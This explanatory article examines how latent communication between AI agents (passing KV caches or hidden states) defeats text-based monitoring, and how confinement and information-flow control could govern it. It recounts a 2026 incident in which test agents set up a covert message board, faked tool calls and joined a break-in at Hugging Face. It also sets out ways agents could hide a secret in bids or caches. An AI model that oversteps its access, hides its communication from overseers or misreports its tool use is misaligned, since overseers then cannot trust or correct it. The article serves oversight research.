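# Monitoring AI agents that communicate through hidden states instead of text

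## What text monitoring relies on and what changes when agents send vectors

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task with tools or other models and can act on the result, for example by running code, sending an email or placing an order. Developers often assign several agents to one job, such as one to plan and another to carry out the plan. The agents normally coordinate by writing to each other in plain language, and people monitor them by reading these messages. In latent communication, one agent instead sends another the vectors (lists of numbers) that it computed inside the model, without producing any text. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the engineering motive. With text, the sender has to turn its internal state into words and the receiver has to turn the words back into internal state, and a short message may leave out the sender's doubts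 and the alternatives it considered. Latent communication makes the agents harder to oversee because the transcript, the readable record of their text and actions, no longer contains what they told each other.

### Tokens, hidden states and the KV cache

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a vector in a table. This vector, the token's embedding, has several thousand entries in a large model. It then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds another vector to it. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the last position's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

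Nearly all current models are transformers, whose layers use a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier positions. At each layer the model computes three further vectors from every hidden state: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To update position *t*, it compares the query at *t* with the key of every position *s* up to *t*, and takes a weighted average of the values:

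output at *t* = Σₛ αₜₛ vₛ, with αₜₛ proportional to exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d),

where *d* is the length of a key. A position whose key fits the query well contributes a lot, the others little. The keys and values of past positions never change afterwards, so the model stores them instead of computing them again for each new token. That store is the KV cache. It covers every position at every layer, and when the model writes its next token, the cache is its only access to what it has read so far. Anyone who copies the cache into a second copy of the same model therefore lets the second copy carry on much as though it had read the first one's documents itself. *KVMARK* (2026), a paper on protecting such transfers from tampering, calls this a latent handoff. Hidden states and embeddings can serve as messages too. All of these are latent messages, and the path they take from one agent to the other is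 a latent channel.

### Monitors that read the chain of thought

Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A transcript that includes the raw chain of thought shows an agent's reasoning alongside its messages and tool calls. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), written by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, calls this visibility an unusual opportunity for safety. In the paper, a monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads the chain of thought and flags what looks suspicious. The host, the party that runs the agents, can then block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely.

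Korbak and colleagues argue that text monitoring works because of how information moves in a transformer. Information travels up through the layers and across to later positions, but never back down, so a result from a high layer can reach a low layer again only through the token the model writes. If a task takes more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out, the model has to write some of them down. Because the model learned from human writing, the text by default means what it appears to mean. On easier tasks the model could keep its reasoning inside, but it tends to write it out. That tendency has been useful, since models that exploited flaws in their tests have written "Let's hack", but it is less reliable because a model that becomes aware of the monitor may stop doing it. Korbak and colleagues also concede that harmful reasoning could stay in the hidden states while the visible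 part looks benign.

They called the opportunity fragile, mostly because of how developers train models. Heavier reinforcement learning on outcomes does little to keep a model's reasoning legible. Rewarding chains of thought that look short or inoffensive can make the text a worse guide to how the model reached its decision. Training pressure on the final answer can also affect the chain of thought, since largely the same weights produce both. A new architecture might let the model reason in vectors without writing any text. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, gave a similar warning in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), and named commercial as well as technical pressure.

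In the tests reported in *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer chains were typically easier to monitor. But developers have since raised concerns. Davies and Bearman (2026) reviewed developers' disclosures up to October 2026 in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all expressed concern about the monitorability of their newest models, and that OpenAI had acknowledged a "substantial decrease" for its Astra model. They knew of no leading model confirmed to use an architecture that reasons in vectors instead of text.

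*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways a monitor can fail: the text lacks the relevant information, the text contains it but nobody can understand it, or the monitor understands it and still draws the wrong conclusion. The first failure occurs when a model stops writing its reasoning down. Latent messages between agents raise a related problem that is closer to the second. A latent message may hold far more of the sender's state than a paragraph would, so the information is probably there, but no one can read it. A better text monitor does not help, because it has no text to read. *LCGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for shared caches, notes that existing safeguards for multi-agent systems check agents' text and tool use, and so do not limit what agents pass in latent form.

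### What readable messages made possible in July 2026

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows some of what an overseer gains when agents communicate in text. Agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity, and meant to keep apart, set up an unsanctioned message board and took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials and took first steps to contain the agents. Anyone who wanted to know how the break-in at Hugging Face had happened now had to reconstruct it, but they could read the messages the agents had left in text.

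Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists over 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. The investigators could trace a message to the agent that wrote it and the agents that read it. They drew 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one, and estimated from the results that the transcripts covered the agents that wrote well over 95 per cent of the relevant traffic. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators reconstructed approximate ones and tested the method on 20 actions for which OpenAI could retrieve the exact time. They sorted messages by purpose and plotted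 each kind hour by hour. They could also see how the agents divided the work, and found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received assignments that originated with one coordinating agent. Because the agents had written down their reasons, the investigators could assess their motive, which seems to have been to learn how the test's scorer worked more than to steal answers.

In its own technical report on the incident, OpenAI reviewed chains of thought from further back, during training. It found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had become sharply more frequent over one training run. It also concluded that the monitoring it has since put in place would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This conclusion is OpenAI's retrospective judgement of its own system, and METR did not set out to check it.

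The messages were long strings of capitals and abbreviations that meant little without context, and the investigators mistook one agent's name for a phase of a project until their third visit. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked, though all the cases that METR found were small tests. There was so much text that the three investigators had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. Text can drift much further from English than these messages did. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) charged cooperating agents for every character and let them confer between rounds. One pair came to write "@L12gA" for an instruction that takes 29 words in English.

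Still, an analyst can begin to work out an obscure abbreviation by finding the same string in other messages and checking what its recipients did after reading it. If the agents had exchanged blocks of KV cache instead, the messages would have been arrays of numbers. A careful host might still have logged who sent how much to whom and when, and the agents' private chains of thought might have revealed part of the content.

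### A planner, a bidder and four things that are easy to confuse

Suppose a firm wants to buy a warehouse at auction for a client and gives the job to two agents. The planner reads the client's confidential file, which says the client will pay at most €840,000. The bidder places the bids, which everyone can see. A seller who guesses the limit can push the price up to it, so the firm wants only the planner to know it. The bidder should get only a strategy: where to open, how fast to raise, and at what price to stop and ask.

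If the planner writes the strategy in English, anyone can check whether the figure is in it. If the planner hands over its whole KV cache, the cache includes the keys and values for the positions where the planner read "840,000" and for later positions that drew on them, even if nobody intended to share that information. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) describes a real, similar design for medical diagnosis across institutions. Hospital agents keep patients' records on site but pass on compact blocks of KV cache, and the designers list leakage as a concern.

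The handoff from planner to bidder is a declared latent channel, because the firm built it and knows that it exists, even if nobody there can read what goes through it. A covert channel carries information although no one designed or permitted it to, and it can be legible. The message board of July 2026 was a covert channel. According to OpenAI, the agents put their notes into directory names in a service for distributing software packages. In the auction, the bids could become a covert channel if the bidder offered €612,840 and an accomplice knew to look at the last three digits. A covert channel can also run inside a declared one, for example if a latent message that the firm approved for passing on a strategy also carries the price limit.

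Steganography hides a code inside ordinary text. The transcript is complete and sounds harmless, but the choice of words conveys something else to a reader who knows the code. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence of steganography in Astra's chains of thought. The "@L12gA" of the *GlossoGen* agents is not steganography, since anyone can see that it is a code.

Latent reasoning involves only one model, which does more of its work in hidden states before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported on one such technique, recurrent depth, in connection with Astra. People confuse latent reasoning with latent communication because both take reasoning out of the text, but a measure of one can miss the other. In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research suggests that companies report "opaque serial depth", roughly the longest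 run of consecutive computing steps that a system can take without going through readable text. Redwood cautions that agents which share parts of a KV cache may add very little to this depth and yet communicate a worrying amount. A company could therefore report a low opaque serial depth even if its agents send each other messages that no one can read.

### Three observers

How much an observer can learn about the planner and the bidder depends on what the observer can access. The first observer, which might be the client, an auditor with the logs or an automated text monitor, sees only the transcript. If the bidder stops at €838,000, it may have known the limit or it may have thought the warehouse was worth no more, and this observer can't tell which from the transcript.

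The host can do much more, because the agents run on its machines. It can copy the latent message, measure it, remove parts of it, or replace it with a mismatched message (a well-formed one from a different auction) and see whether the bids change. It also has the model's weights, which matter more than they would for text because the numbers in a KV cache have meaning only in relation to the model that computed them. However, a host can have this access and still not use it. Responders at OpenAI had already come across an improvised message board in late June 2026, but by OpenAI's own account, the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp its significance before the tests resumed.

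An outside reviewer, such as a regulator or an independent evaluator, depends on what the host provides. METR's investigators could not query the main model involved or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves. They worked with transcripts that OpenAI selected, and received a broader set after pointing out gaps in the first. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text they published. The investigators could make one check themselves, because a message on the board should have an author somewhere in the transcripts and they could look for it. A reviewer of latent messages would have to verify that the recorded vectors are the ones the agents exchanged, and would then need the model or the host's tools to interpret them.

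Davies and Bearman say third parties need access to raw chains of thought to verify anything else a developer reports about monitorability. For systems with several agents, Redwood Research asks companies to disclose whether their agents communicate in latents, keep shared memories in latents or receive parts of each other's KV caches. It thinks outsiders could verify what companies report about their architectures through interviews with employees and a route for whistleblowers, without seeing the architecture itself. A review of the auction would start with the disclosure about latents and caches, because a reviewer who does not know that the planner passed on its cache will search the transcript for the price limit, fail to find it, and conclude that the bidder never had it.

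## How one agent's internal state is passed to another

A latent message leaves the sender's computation at one point and enters the receiver's at another, and its numbers must have roughly the same meaning in both models. Researchers have built messages from embeddings, hidden states and KV cache entries, the three kinds of vector introduced above. The choice of vector affects how much of the sender's state is passed on, how closely related the two models must be, and what a host could copy or block on the way.

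### Embeddings

When a model picks one token to write, it discards the probabilities of all the others. In an example from *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote "9" where the correct digit was "6". The model had also assigned some probability to "6", but another agent reading the text would see only the "9".

Their method, CIPHER, leaves out the choice. At step *t* the sender computes an average of all the token embeddings in its vocabulary, weighted by probability:

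ē(*t*) = Σᵢ pᵢ(*t*) eᵢ, with p(*t*) = softmax(logits(*t*) / *T*),

where eᵢ is the embedding of token *i*, the logits are the model's raw scores for the tokens, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability is spread. Near *T* = 0 the average is simply the embedding of the likeliest token. The sender feeds ē(*t*) back into its own input as if it were an ordinary token and carries on until the token nearest to the new vector is the one that marks the end of a text. The receiver gets the whole sequence of vectors at its input, after the embeddings of its prompt. To recover a readable answer at the end, the system replaces each vector with the nearest token.

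The two models must share a vocabulary, because the probabilities refer to particular tokens, but their embedding tables can differ. When LLaMA-65B sent a message to LLaMA2-70B, Pham and colleagues computed the average from the receiver's table so that the receiver could use the vectors. Debates between two models scored 0.5 to 5 percentage points higher with CIPHER than with text. The benefit seems to come from positions where the sender was uncertain about the next token, because blending embeddings only there worked about as well as blending them everywhere.

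### Hidden states

CIPHER does not reduce computation, since the sender still produces one vector for every token it would have written. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025), the sender passes a single vector and generates no text. The sender processes its prompt up to layer *k*, and the receiver processes its own prompt up to layer *j*. The system then combines their hidden states at the last token, **a** from the sender and **b** from the receiver, and replaces **b** with the result before the receiver continues. Ramesh and Li tried adding the two vectors, averaging them, and replacing **b** with **a**. Replacement at layer 26 in both models worked best in their coordination games.

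In one of these games, the sender reads "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens" and the receiver has to say which country Alice is in. With two copies of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the receiver was right 2 per cent of the time without a message, 77 per cent with a text message and 83 per cent with the grafted vector. A single model that read both prompts was right 86 per cent of the time. On reasoning benchmarks, both agents see the same question, so two copies of one model would have identical states and no new information to exchange. Ramesh and Li therefore paired different models. The graft beat text debate by up to 27 per cent, but on grade-school maths it scored 64 and text debate scored 75.

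Overwriting the receiver's last hidden state can hurt its performance. Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) found in *KVComm* that the last token's state matters most in the later layers, and that grafting performed much worse than their own method across a range of question-answering tasks. Ramesh and Li had thought overwriting was harmless because most of what the receiver needs is in its earlier positions.

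*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Interlat, which feeds the sender's hidden states to the receiver as input without directly changing the receiver's own states. As the sender writes a plan, the system saves the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicted each token. A small trained adapter rescales these vectors, which then enter the receiver's input between two special markers, in place of the plan's text. The receiver is also trained, with rewards for making different predictions when the message is mismatched, since it otherwise learns to ignore messages, and for staying close to the predictions it would make from the written plan.

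On familiar tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, Interlat's Qwen2.5-7B receiver succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for a model fine-tuned on written plans. Without the adapter, Interlat's success rate fell to 4 per cent. On the MATH benchmark, written plans did slightly better overall. In this version, a host can still log the plan as text, although the receiver acts on the vectors. In a second version, the sender feeds its hidden states back into itself instead of writing a plan. This cut the time to produce a message from 9.2 seconds to under half a second, but it left the host no written plan to log.

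ThoughtComm (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*) adds a central component that collects the states of all agents and extracts a set of underlying "latent thoughts" from them. It estimates which thoughts the agents share and which are private, then gives each agent the ones relevant to it.

### KV caches

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, combine latent reasoning with a cache handoff in a system called LatentMAS. An agent first reads its instructions and the question. It then takes its last-layer hidden state *h* and, without choosing a token, uses it as the next input. Hidden states and embeddings have different statistics, so the system first multiplies *h* by a matrix:

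e = *h* Wₐ, with Wₐ ≈ W_out⁺ W_in.

Here W_in is the embedding table, W_out is the matrix that turns a hidden state into token scores, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, the closest equivalent of an inverse for a matrix that has none. Wₐ roughly reverses the output step and then applies the input step. It is computed from the model's existing weights, so it needs no training. The agent repeats the loop for up to 80 steps, and each step adds keys and values to its cache.

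The system then copies the cache from every layer and places it in front of the next agent's cache at the same layer:

K₂ ← [K₁ ; K₂], V₂ ← [V₁ ; V₂].

The second agent can now attend to the first agent's entries. It runs its own latent steps and passes the enlarged cache on. Only the last agent writes text. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which builds on the same design, specifies that each agent forwards the cache it inherited along with the entries from its own reading and latent steps. In the warehouse auction, if the bidder passed its cache to a third agent that writes emails to the seller, that agent would also receive the planner's entries for the client's confidential file.

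KVComm sends only some of the layers. The sender reads a document once, without knowing what the receiver will be asked about it. Shi and colleagues score each layer *l* by

S(*l*) = α A(*l*) + (1 − α) exp(−(*l* − μ)² / 2σ²),

where A(*l*) measures how much attention a question pays to the document at that layer and the second term favours layers around a chosen depth μ. The number α sets the balance between the two. The sender transmits the highest-scoring layers, and the receiver places them in front of its own entries at the same depth. One example is enough to choose the layers for a pair of models and a type of task. With as few as 30 per cent of the layers, the receiver did about as well as a single model that had read everything. A sender that has to write text must guess which parts of the document will matter, whereas KVComm's receiver can search the cache once it has the question.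 That is convenient, but it also means that nobody selects what the receiver should know.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, let different models exchange caches. Both models read the same input, and a trained network called a fuser computes a correction to the receiver's cache at each layer *n*:

Cₙ ← Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, Cˢ_g(n)).

Cₙ is the receiver's cache at layer *n*, and Cˢ_g(n) is the sender's cache at the layer paired with it. The fuser projects both caches into a common form and weights the result according to the input, producing a correction to the receiver's cache. A gate turns this correction on or off for the whole layer. Training changes only the fuser, not the two language models. Because the correction is added to the receiver's existing entries, the fused cache is the same length as the original and contains no separate block from the sender. To inspect or remove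 the message, a host must act before fusion or keep a copy of the receiver's original cache.

### Same model, different model

Two copies of one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) can exchange caches directly because they compute queries, keys and values with the same matrices, so the second copy's queries work with the first copy's keys as they do with its own. The system still has to keep token positions correct, since most current models encode a token's position by rotating its key.

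Having vectors of the same size is not enough for two separately trained models to exchange internal states directly. Attention uses queries and keys only through their dot products. Leaving positions aside, rotating every query and key in a layer by the same matrix R changes none of these products, because (R*q*)·(R*k*) = *q*·*k*. Nothing in training favors one rotation over another, so two models can represent the same fact with very different numbers. They may also differ in vocabulary, number of layers and vector size. Fine-tuned versions of one base model usually stay close enough for direct exchange, which is why Shi and colleagues limit KVComm to such pairs.

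To handle differences in vocabulary, Fu and colleagues convert each of the receiver's tokens back to characters and split those with the sender's tokenizer. They pair the two models' layers starting from the last layer of each and working backward. They also compared the raw caches of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B and found that they occupied separate regions. A small trained network could move the 4B model's cache into the 0.6B model's region, though the result filled only part of that region.

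Cache-to-Cache assumes that the receiver has read the same input as the sender. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also study receivers that have not read it. In a preliminary test, they used Qwen3-4B as both sender and receiver and blanked out parts of the cache. When the receiver was given the maths question, 10 of the cache's 288 parts were enough for 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 92 per cent with all of them. Without the question, accuracy stayed low until more than half of the parts were in place.

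The adapter translates the sender's key-value cache for all of the receiver's layers. It strips the sender's position rotations from the keys, pairs layers at similar relative depth, passes each group of keys and values through its own small network, and applies the receiver's rotations. The adapter is first trained for 30,000 steps to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have computed from the same text. It is then trained for another 2,000 steps to help the receiver produce correct solutions, half the time without access to the question.

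Chen and colleagues tested all six directed pairs of Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B on six benchmarks. With the question hidden from the receiver, the adapter beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of the 36 combinations. Text won the other three, all on the MATH-500 benchmark. This shows that a translated cache can carry a whole question from one model to another, but it is weaker evidence against text than the 33 wins suggest. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the text condition scored between 19 and 28 per cent, which is about chance, presumably because the senders' messages left out the answer options. Text would have done far better if the sender had copied the question into its message, since the same receivers score around 90 per cent on one of these benchmarks, ARC-Challenge, when they see the question. Cache-to-Cache was also tested outside the conditions it was designed for.

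When both agents could see the question, text did better on two of the three benchmarks that were not used to train the adapter. Transfer from Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B also worked, but when the question was hidden, it beat text only on the three benchmarks used in training. Each new pair of models needs a new adapter, so a firm that mixes agents from many families would have to train many adapters.

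### What latent messages save

Text is slow because the sender has to produce it one token at a time. In a timing test by Fu and colleagues with two very small models, the text exchange took 1,596 milliseconds, including 1,312 for the sender to write 80 tokens, while Cache-to-Cache took 445 milliseconds. On average, Cache-to-Cache was 2.5 times as fast as text and 3.1 to 5.4 per cent more accurate.

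The LatentMAS figures are larger. Zou and colleagues ran Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on nine benchmarks in maths, science, common sense and coding. They tested two teams of agents, one a chain of planner, critic, refiner and solver, and the other a group of specialists reporting to a summariser. They compared each team using LatentMAS with the same team communicating in text and with a single model.

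| Average change with LatentMAS | Chain | Specialists and summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, against a single model | +14.6% | +13.3% |
| Accuracy, against the text team | +2.8% | +4.6% |
| Output tokens, against the text team | −70.8% | −83.7% |
| Speed, against the text team | 4 times as fast | 4.3 times as fast |

Most of LatentMAS's gain over a single model comes from using a team. Across the 24 Qwen3 results for the chain, LatentMAS scored on average about 7.7 percentage points above the single model, and the text team scored about 6.2 points above it. LatentMAS beat the text team in 18 cases, tied in two and lost in four. Some of the wins are tiny. On the AIME competition problems, a gap of 3.3 points is one problem in thirty. Tests with mismatched messages are needed to tell whether the content of the caches produced even the gain over the text team. The saving in time over the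 text team is clearer, but LatentMAS was slower than a single model working alone in 21 of the 24 cases.

Caches are also bulky. Chen and colleagues estimate about 27 to 30 megabytes per message, against 3 to 4 kilobytes of text. Liu puts the trade-off as a break-even condition:

time saved > setup + S/B + alignment + injection,

where S is the size of the message and B is the bandwidth between the agents. On a single machine the transfer can cost almost nothing. Over a slow network, or with a short prompt that the receiver could have read quickly anyway, text may be faster. The economic pull towards latent messages is therefore strongest where one operator runs many copies of one model in the same data centre.

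### Reuse that only saves computation

A server may also copy a KV cache to avoid repeating computation, not to communicate. If ten agents start from the same long instructions, the server can process the instructions once and share the cache with all ten. Each agent gets the same entries it would have computed from them itself. Liu distinguishes this reuse from messages meant to improve collaboration. Unlike those messages, pure reuse leaves an overseer with a complete transcript.

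The boundary is easy to cross by accident, because the cache entries for a passage depend on everything that came before it. Fu and colleagues showed this by placing worked examples before a question. A model that saw only the question was right 58.4 per cent of the time. When the model read the examples first and the experimenters then deleted the examples' entries from the cache, it was right 62.3 per cent of the time. Keeping all the entries raised this only to 63.4 per cent, so the question's entries already held most of the benefit of the examples.

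The same could happen with the client's price limit if the planner reads it before a public description of the warehouse. A host that gives the description's entries to the bidder to save time, or that deletes only the confidential file's entries, may still pass on traces of the limit. Reuse avoids this risk when both agents have exactly the same text up to the end of the reused passage, which a host can check.

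### Research and deployment

Latent messaging between agents is an active area of research. *SkillMem* (October 2026) adds an external memory of skills to LatentMAS, and *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) tries to shrink the caches LatentMAS passes on. The experiments mostly use open models with up to 14 billion parameters on standard benchmarks. Du and colleagues presented Interlat at a leading language-processing conference in July 2026 and still called it a feasibility study. Liu lists real-world deployment among the open problems.

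As of early December 2026, no commercial product is publicly known to let its agents exchange latent messages, although cache reuse is a standard feature of the software that serves language models. Customers who reach a model only through a company's API cannot build a latent channel, because the API does not expose hidden states or caches. The company has the weights and could build one without its customers seeing any change. Latent channels are also easy to build with open models. LatentMAS, for example, needs no training and passes caches between agents through an ordinary option in Hugging Face's Transformers library.

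## Confinement and information-flow control for latent messages

A host that cannot read a latent message can still control where the message goes. Computer security researchers took up a similar problem in the 1970s, when people wanted to run programs they could not inspect on private data. Their methods depend on where data came from and who can receive it, so most of them work the same way for a KV cache as for a text file.

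### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a service, meaning a program that belongs to someone else. The service might pass the data to its owner. The customer could use a wrong answer as evidence that the service had failed, but a leak would generally leave no sign. Confining the service means running it so that it can transmit information only to its caller.

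Lampson sorted possible leaks into storage channels, legitimate channels and covert channels. A storage channel is a file or other memory that the service can write and an outsider can read. A legitimate channel is an output the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill, which the service's owner also receives. A covert channel is something nobody intended for communication, such as the service's effect on the speed of the machine.

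The bill is the closest parallel to a declared latent channel. The owner has to receive it, and the service can encode the customer's data in the amount. Lampson thought that suitably restricting the bill's form would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take much more. In the warehouse auction, the cache that the planner relays to the bidder is legitimate in the same sense, because the firm set it up to carry a bidding strategy. But the cache consists of millions of numbers in no restricted form, so it has plenty of room for the client's price limit. Lampson would not have called the cache a covert channel, though most writers now would.

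Lampson also proposed rules for confinement. A confined program must keep no memory between calls, and any program it calls must be either trusted or confined as well. Under a rule Lampson called masking, the caller must also determine everything the confined program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For the bill, the vendor publishes its prices and the customer works out the amount.

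The planner is the program to confine here, because it has read the client's file. If it keeps its cache from one auction to the next, it breaks the rule about memory. The rule about calling other programs is harder to follow, because the firm does not want to trust the bidder with the limit and can't confine a program whose job is to announce bids in public. The remaining option is to mask the message between the two agents. The host could do this by computing the cache from a text that it has approved, but then sending the cache would have no advantage over sending the text.

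### Listing the paths between agents

Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Ten years later, in 1983, Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* described a systematic way to look for them. The analyst lists every resource that more than one process can use and splits it into attributes, since one process may be able to learn only whether a file is locked and another only its size. The attributes are the rows of a table and the system's operations are the columns. Each cell records whether the operation reads the attribute, modifies it, or both.

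Suppose a third agent, the clerk, writes emails to the seller, and all three agents run on one server and share a memory for notes. A small version for the auction could then look like this, with columns listing agents instead of operations to keep the table short.

| Attribute | Who can change it | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Relayed cache: contents and length | Planner | Bidder, and the clerk if the bidder forwards its cache |
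| Shared memory: notes | Planner, bidder, clerk | Planner, bidder, clerk |
| Shared prefix cache: whether the server has already stored a given passage | Any agent that sends the passage | Any agent that sends the same passage and times the reply |
| Response time of the server | Any agent that adds to the load | Any agent with a clock |

The prefix cache holds entries that the server reuses for requests that begin with the same text. A reply comes sooner if that text is already cached, so one agent may learn what another has sent to the server without receiving a message from it.

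A row is worth examining if an agent that knows the secret can change the attribute and an agent that must not learn the secret can observe the change. Kemmerer adds that the two agents need a way to start the exchange and keep its steps in order. For a timing channel, they also need a clock, and the sender must be able to affect how long the receiver waits. His method assumes one processor that runs one process at a time. A language model server handles many requests at once, so an analyst has more interactions to consider.

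The analyst also has to follow information through several steps. Suppose the bidder reads the relayed cache and then writes a note in the shared memory, which the clerk reads. The note may depend on the client's file, even though the clerk has never opened that file. Kemmerer adds such indirect reads to the table until no new entries appear, which is called taking the transitive closure. In a chain built like LatentMAS, where each agent forwards the cache it inherited, the closure links the client's file to every agent further down the chain.

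The relayed cache would not normally count as a finding, because Kemmerer sets aside pairs of processes that may communicate directly. Access rules already govern the paths between them. The firm could therefore use the matrix to find a forgotten prefix cache, but not a price limit inside an approved cache. The method increases confidence that the analyst has found every channel but does not guarantee it, and some channels become visible only in the program code. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) compared the matrix with a technique based on noninterference by applying both to the design of a secure Honeywell computer.

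### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave an exact definition of what it means for one group of users to have no effect on what another group sees. Let *w* be a sequence of commands from all users, and let p_G(*w*) be the same sequence after deleting every command from group G. Write ⟦*w*⟧ᵤ for what user *u* sees at the end. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if

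⟦*w*⟧ᵤ = ⟦p_G(*w*)⟧ᵤ for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in G′.

The users in G′ then see exactly what they would have seen if G had done nothing. This asks too much of the planner, whose whole purpose is to influence the bids. The firm wants to protect the price limit and does not mind if the seller notices that the bidder has had advice. For this purpose, let *s* be the limit, *x* everything else that goes into the system, and O(*s*, *x*) everything that an unauthorised observer can see. Noninterference then means

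O(*s*, *x*) = O(*s*′, *x*) for all *s*, *s*′ and *x*.

Because language models usually pick their tokens at random, two runs with the same limit may produce different bids. Gray (1992) gave definitions of information-flow security for such probabilistic systems. In the simplest version, the probabilities have to match instead of the outputs:

P(O = *o* | *s*, *x*) = P(O = *o* | *s*′, *x*) for every possible observation *o* and all *s*, *s*′ and *x*.

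If this holds, the mutual information between the limit and the observation is zero for any given *x*, however likely each limit was in advance. The observation must include the timing and number of the bids as well as their amounts.

A host cannot establish this condition by collecting bids and checking that they look normal. Suppose half of all bids normally end in an odd digit, and high and low limits are equally common. A bidder could signal a high limit with an odd digit and a low one with an even digit without changing the overall mix of odd and even digits. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a monitor may know the exact distribution of an agent's messages and still be unable to rule out that they depend on private data, if it doesn't know which data lay behind each message. The paper also shows that restricting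 the interface between the agents can cap the leak even where monitoring would miss it.

Strict noninterference would also make the planner useless to the bidder, because the stopping price could never vary with the client's limit. The firm has to allow some dependence on the secret and control the rest.

### Labels and the component that checks them

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out how to do this with labels. Every piece of data belongs to a security class, and the system's owner decides from which classes information may flow to which others, written A → B. An operator ⊕ gives the class of anything computed from two inputs. If a program computes a value from data in classes A₁ to Aₙ, it may put the result in a place of class B only if

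A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B.

Denning showed that, under mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice. For any two classes, ⊕ then gives the single least restrictive class that is at least as strict as both. The simplest lattice has two classes, public and confidential, and anything computed from confidential data is confidential.

For agents, a label that lists the people and programs allowed to read the data is often more practical. When two labels are combined, only the readers they have in common remain. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) uses labels of this kind. In the auction, everyone may read the description of the warehouse, but only the client and the planner may read the client's file, so only those two may read a strategy based on both.

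Information can also flow without being copied. Denning's example is the instruction "if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0", where *b* starts as a nonzero value. Anyone who later reads *b* learns whether *a* was 0, even if the program left *b* unchanged. She called this an implicit flow. The bidder creates one when it stops bidding, because the seller learns something from the missing bid. Denning left out covert channels such as system load, so labels like hers need to be combined with an analysis like Kemmerer's.

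Security engineers call the component that enforces the rules a reference monitor. It must check every transfer, and the programs it governs must not be able to bypass or change it. For latent messages, it belongs in the software that runs the models, because that software copies the caches. Many experimental systems have no obvious place for it. LatentMAS, for example, can pass a cache from one agent to the next as an ordinary variable inside a single program, and a monitor cannot check that transfer unless the host adds a checkpoint there. A cache fused by Cache-to-Cache contains no separate message to label, so the whole cache must take the combined label of the sender's and the receiver's caches.

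Declassification is the controlled exception to the rules. An authorized person, or a program following a fixed policy, allows a particular piece of restricted data to go to a wider set of readers. For instance, the firm might let the bidder know the stopping price even though it was computed from the client's file.

### How labels spread through a KV cache

Suppose the planner's cache has 1,400 positions. The reader labels follow from what the planner had read by each point.

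| Positions | What the planner reads or writes | Who may read the cache entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1–600 | Instructions and the public description of the warehouse | Everyone |
| 601–1,000 | The client's confidential file | Client and planner |
| 1,001–1,400 | The planner's notes and the strategy | Client and planner |

In a causal transformer, where attention never looks ahead, the key and value at position *t* and layer *l* are a function of the tokens up to *t* and of nothing later:

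(kₜ, vₜ) at layer *l* = F_l(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ).

Suppose the figure "840,000" begins at position 720. The model would have computed the same entries for positions 1 to 719 if the file had named a different limit, so those entries satisfy noninterference exactly. The architecture guarantees this, so the host does not need to test for it. Every entry from position 720 onwards may depend on the figure.

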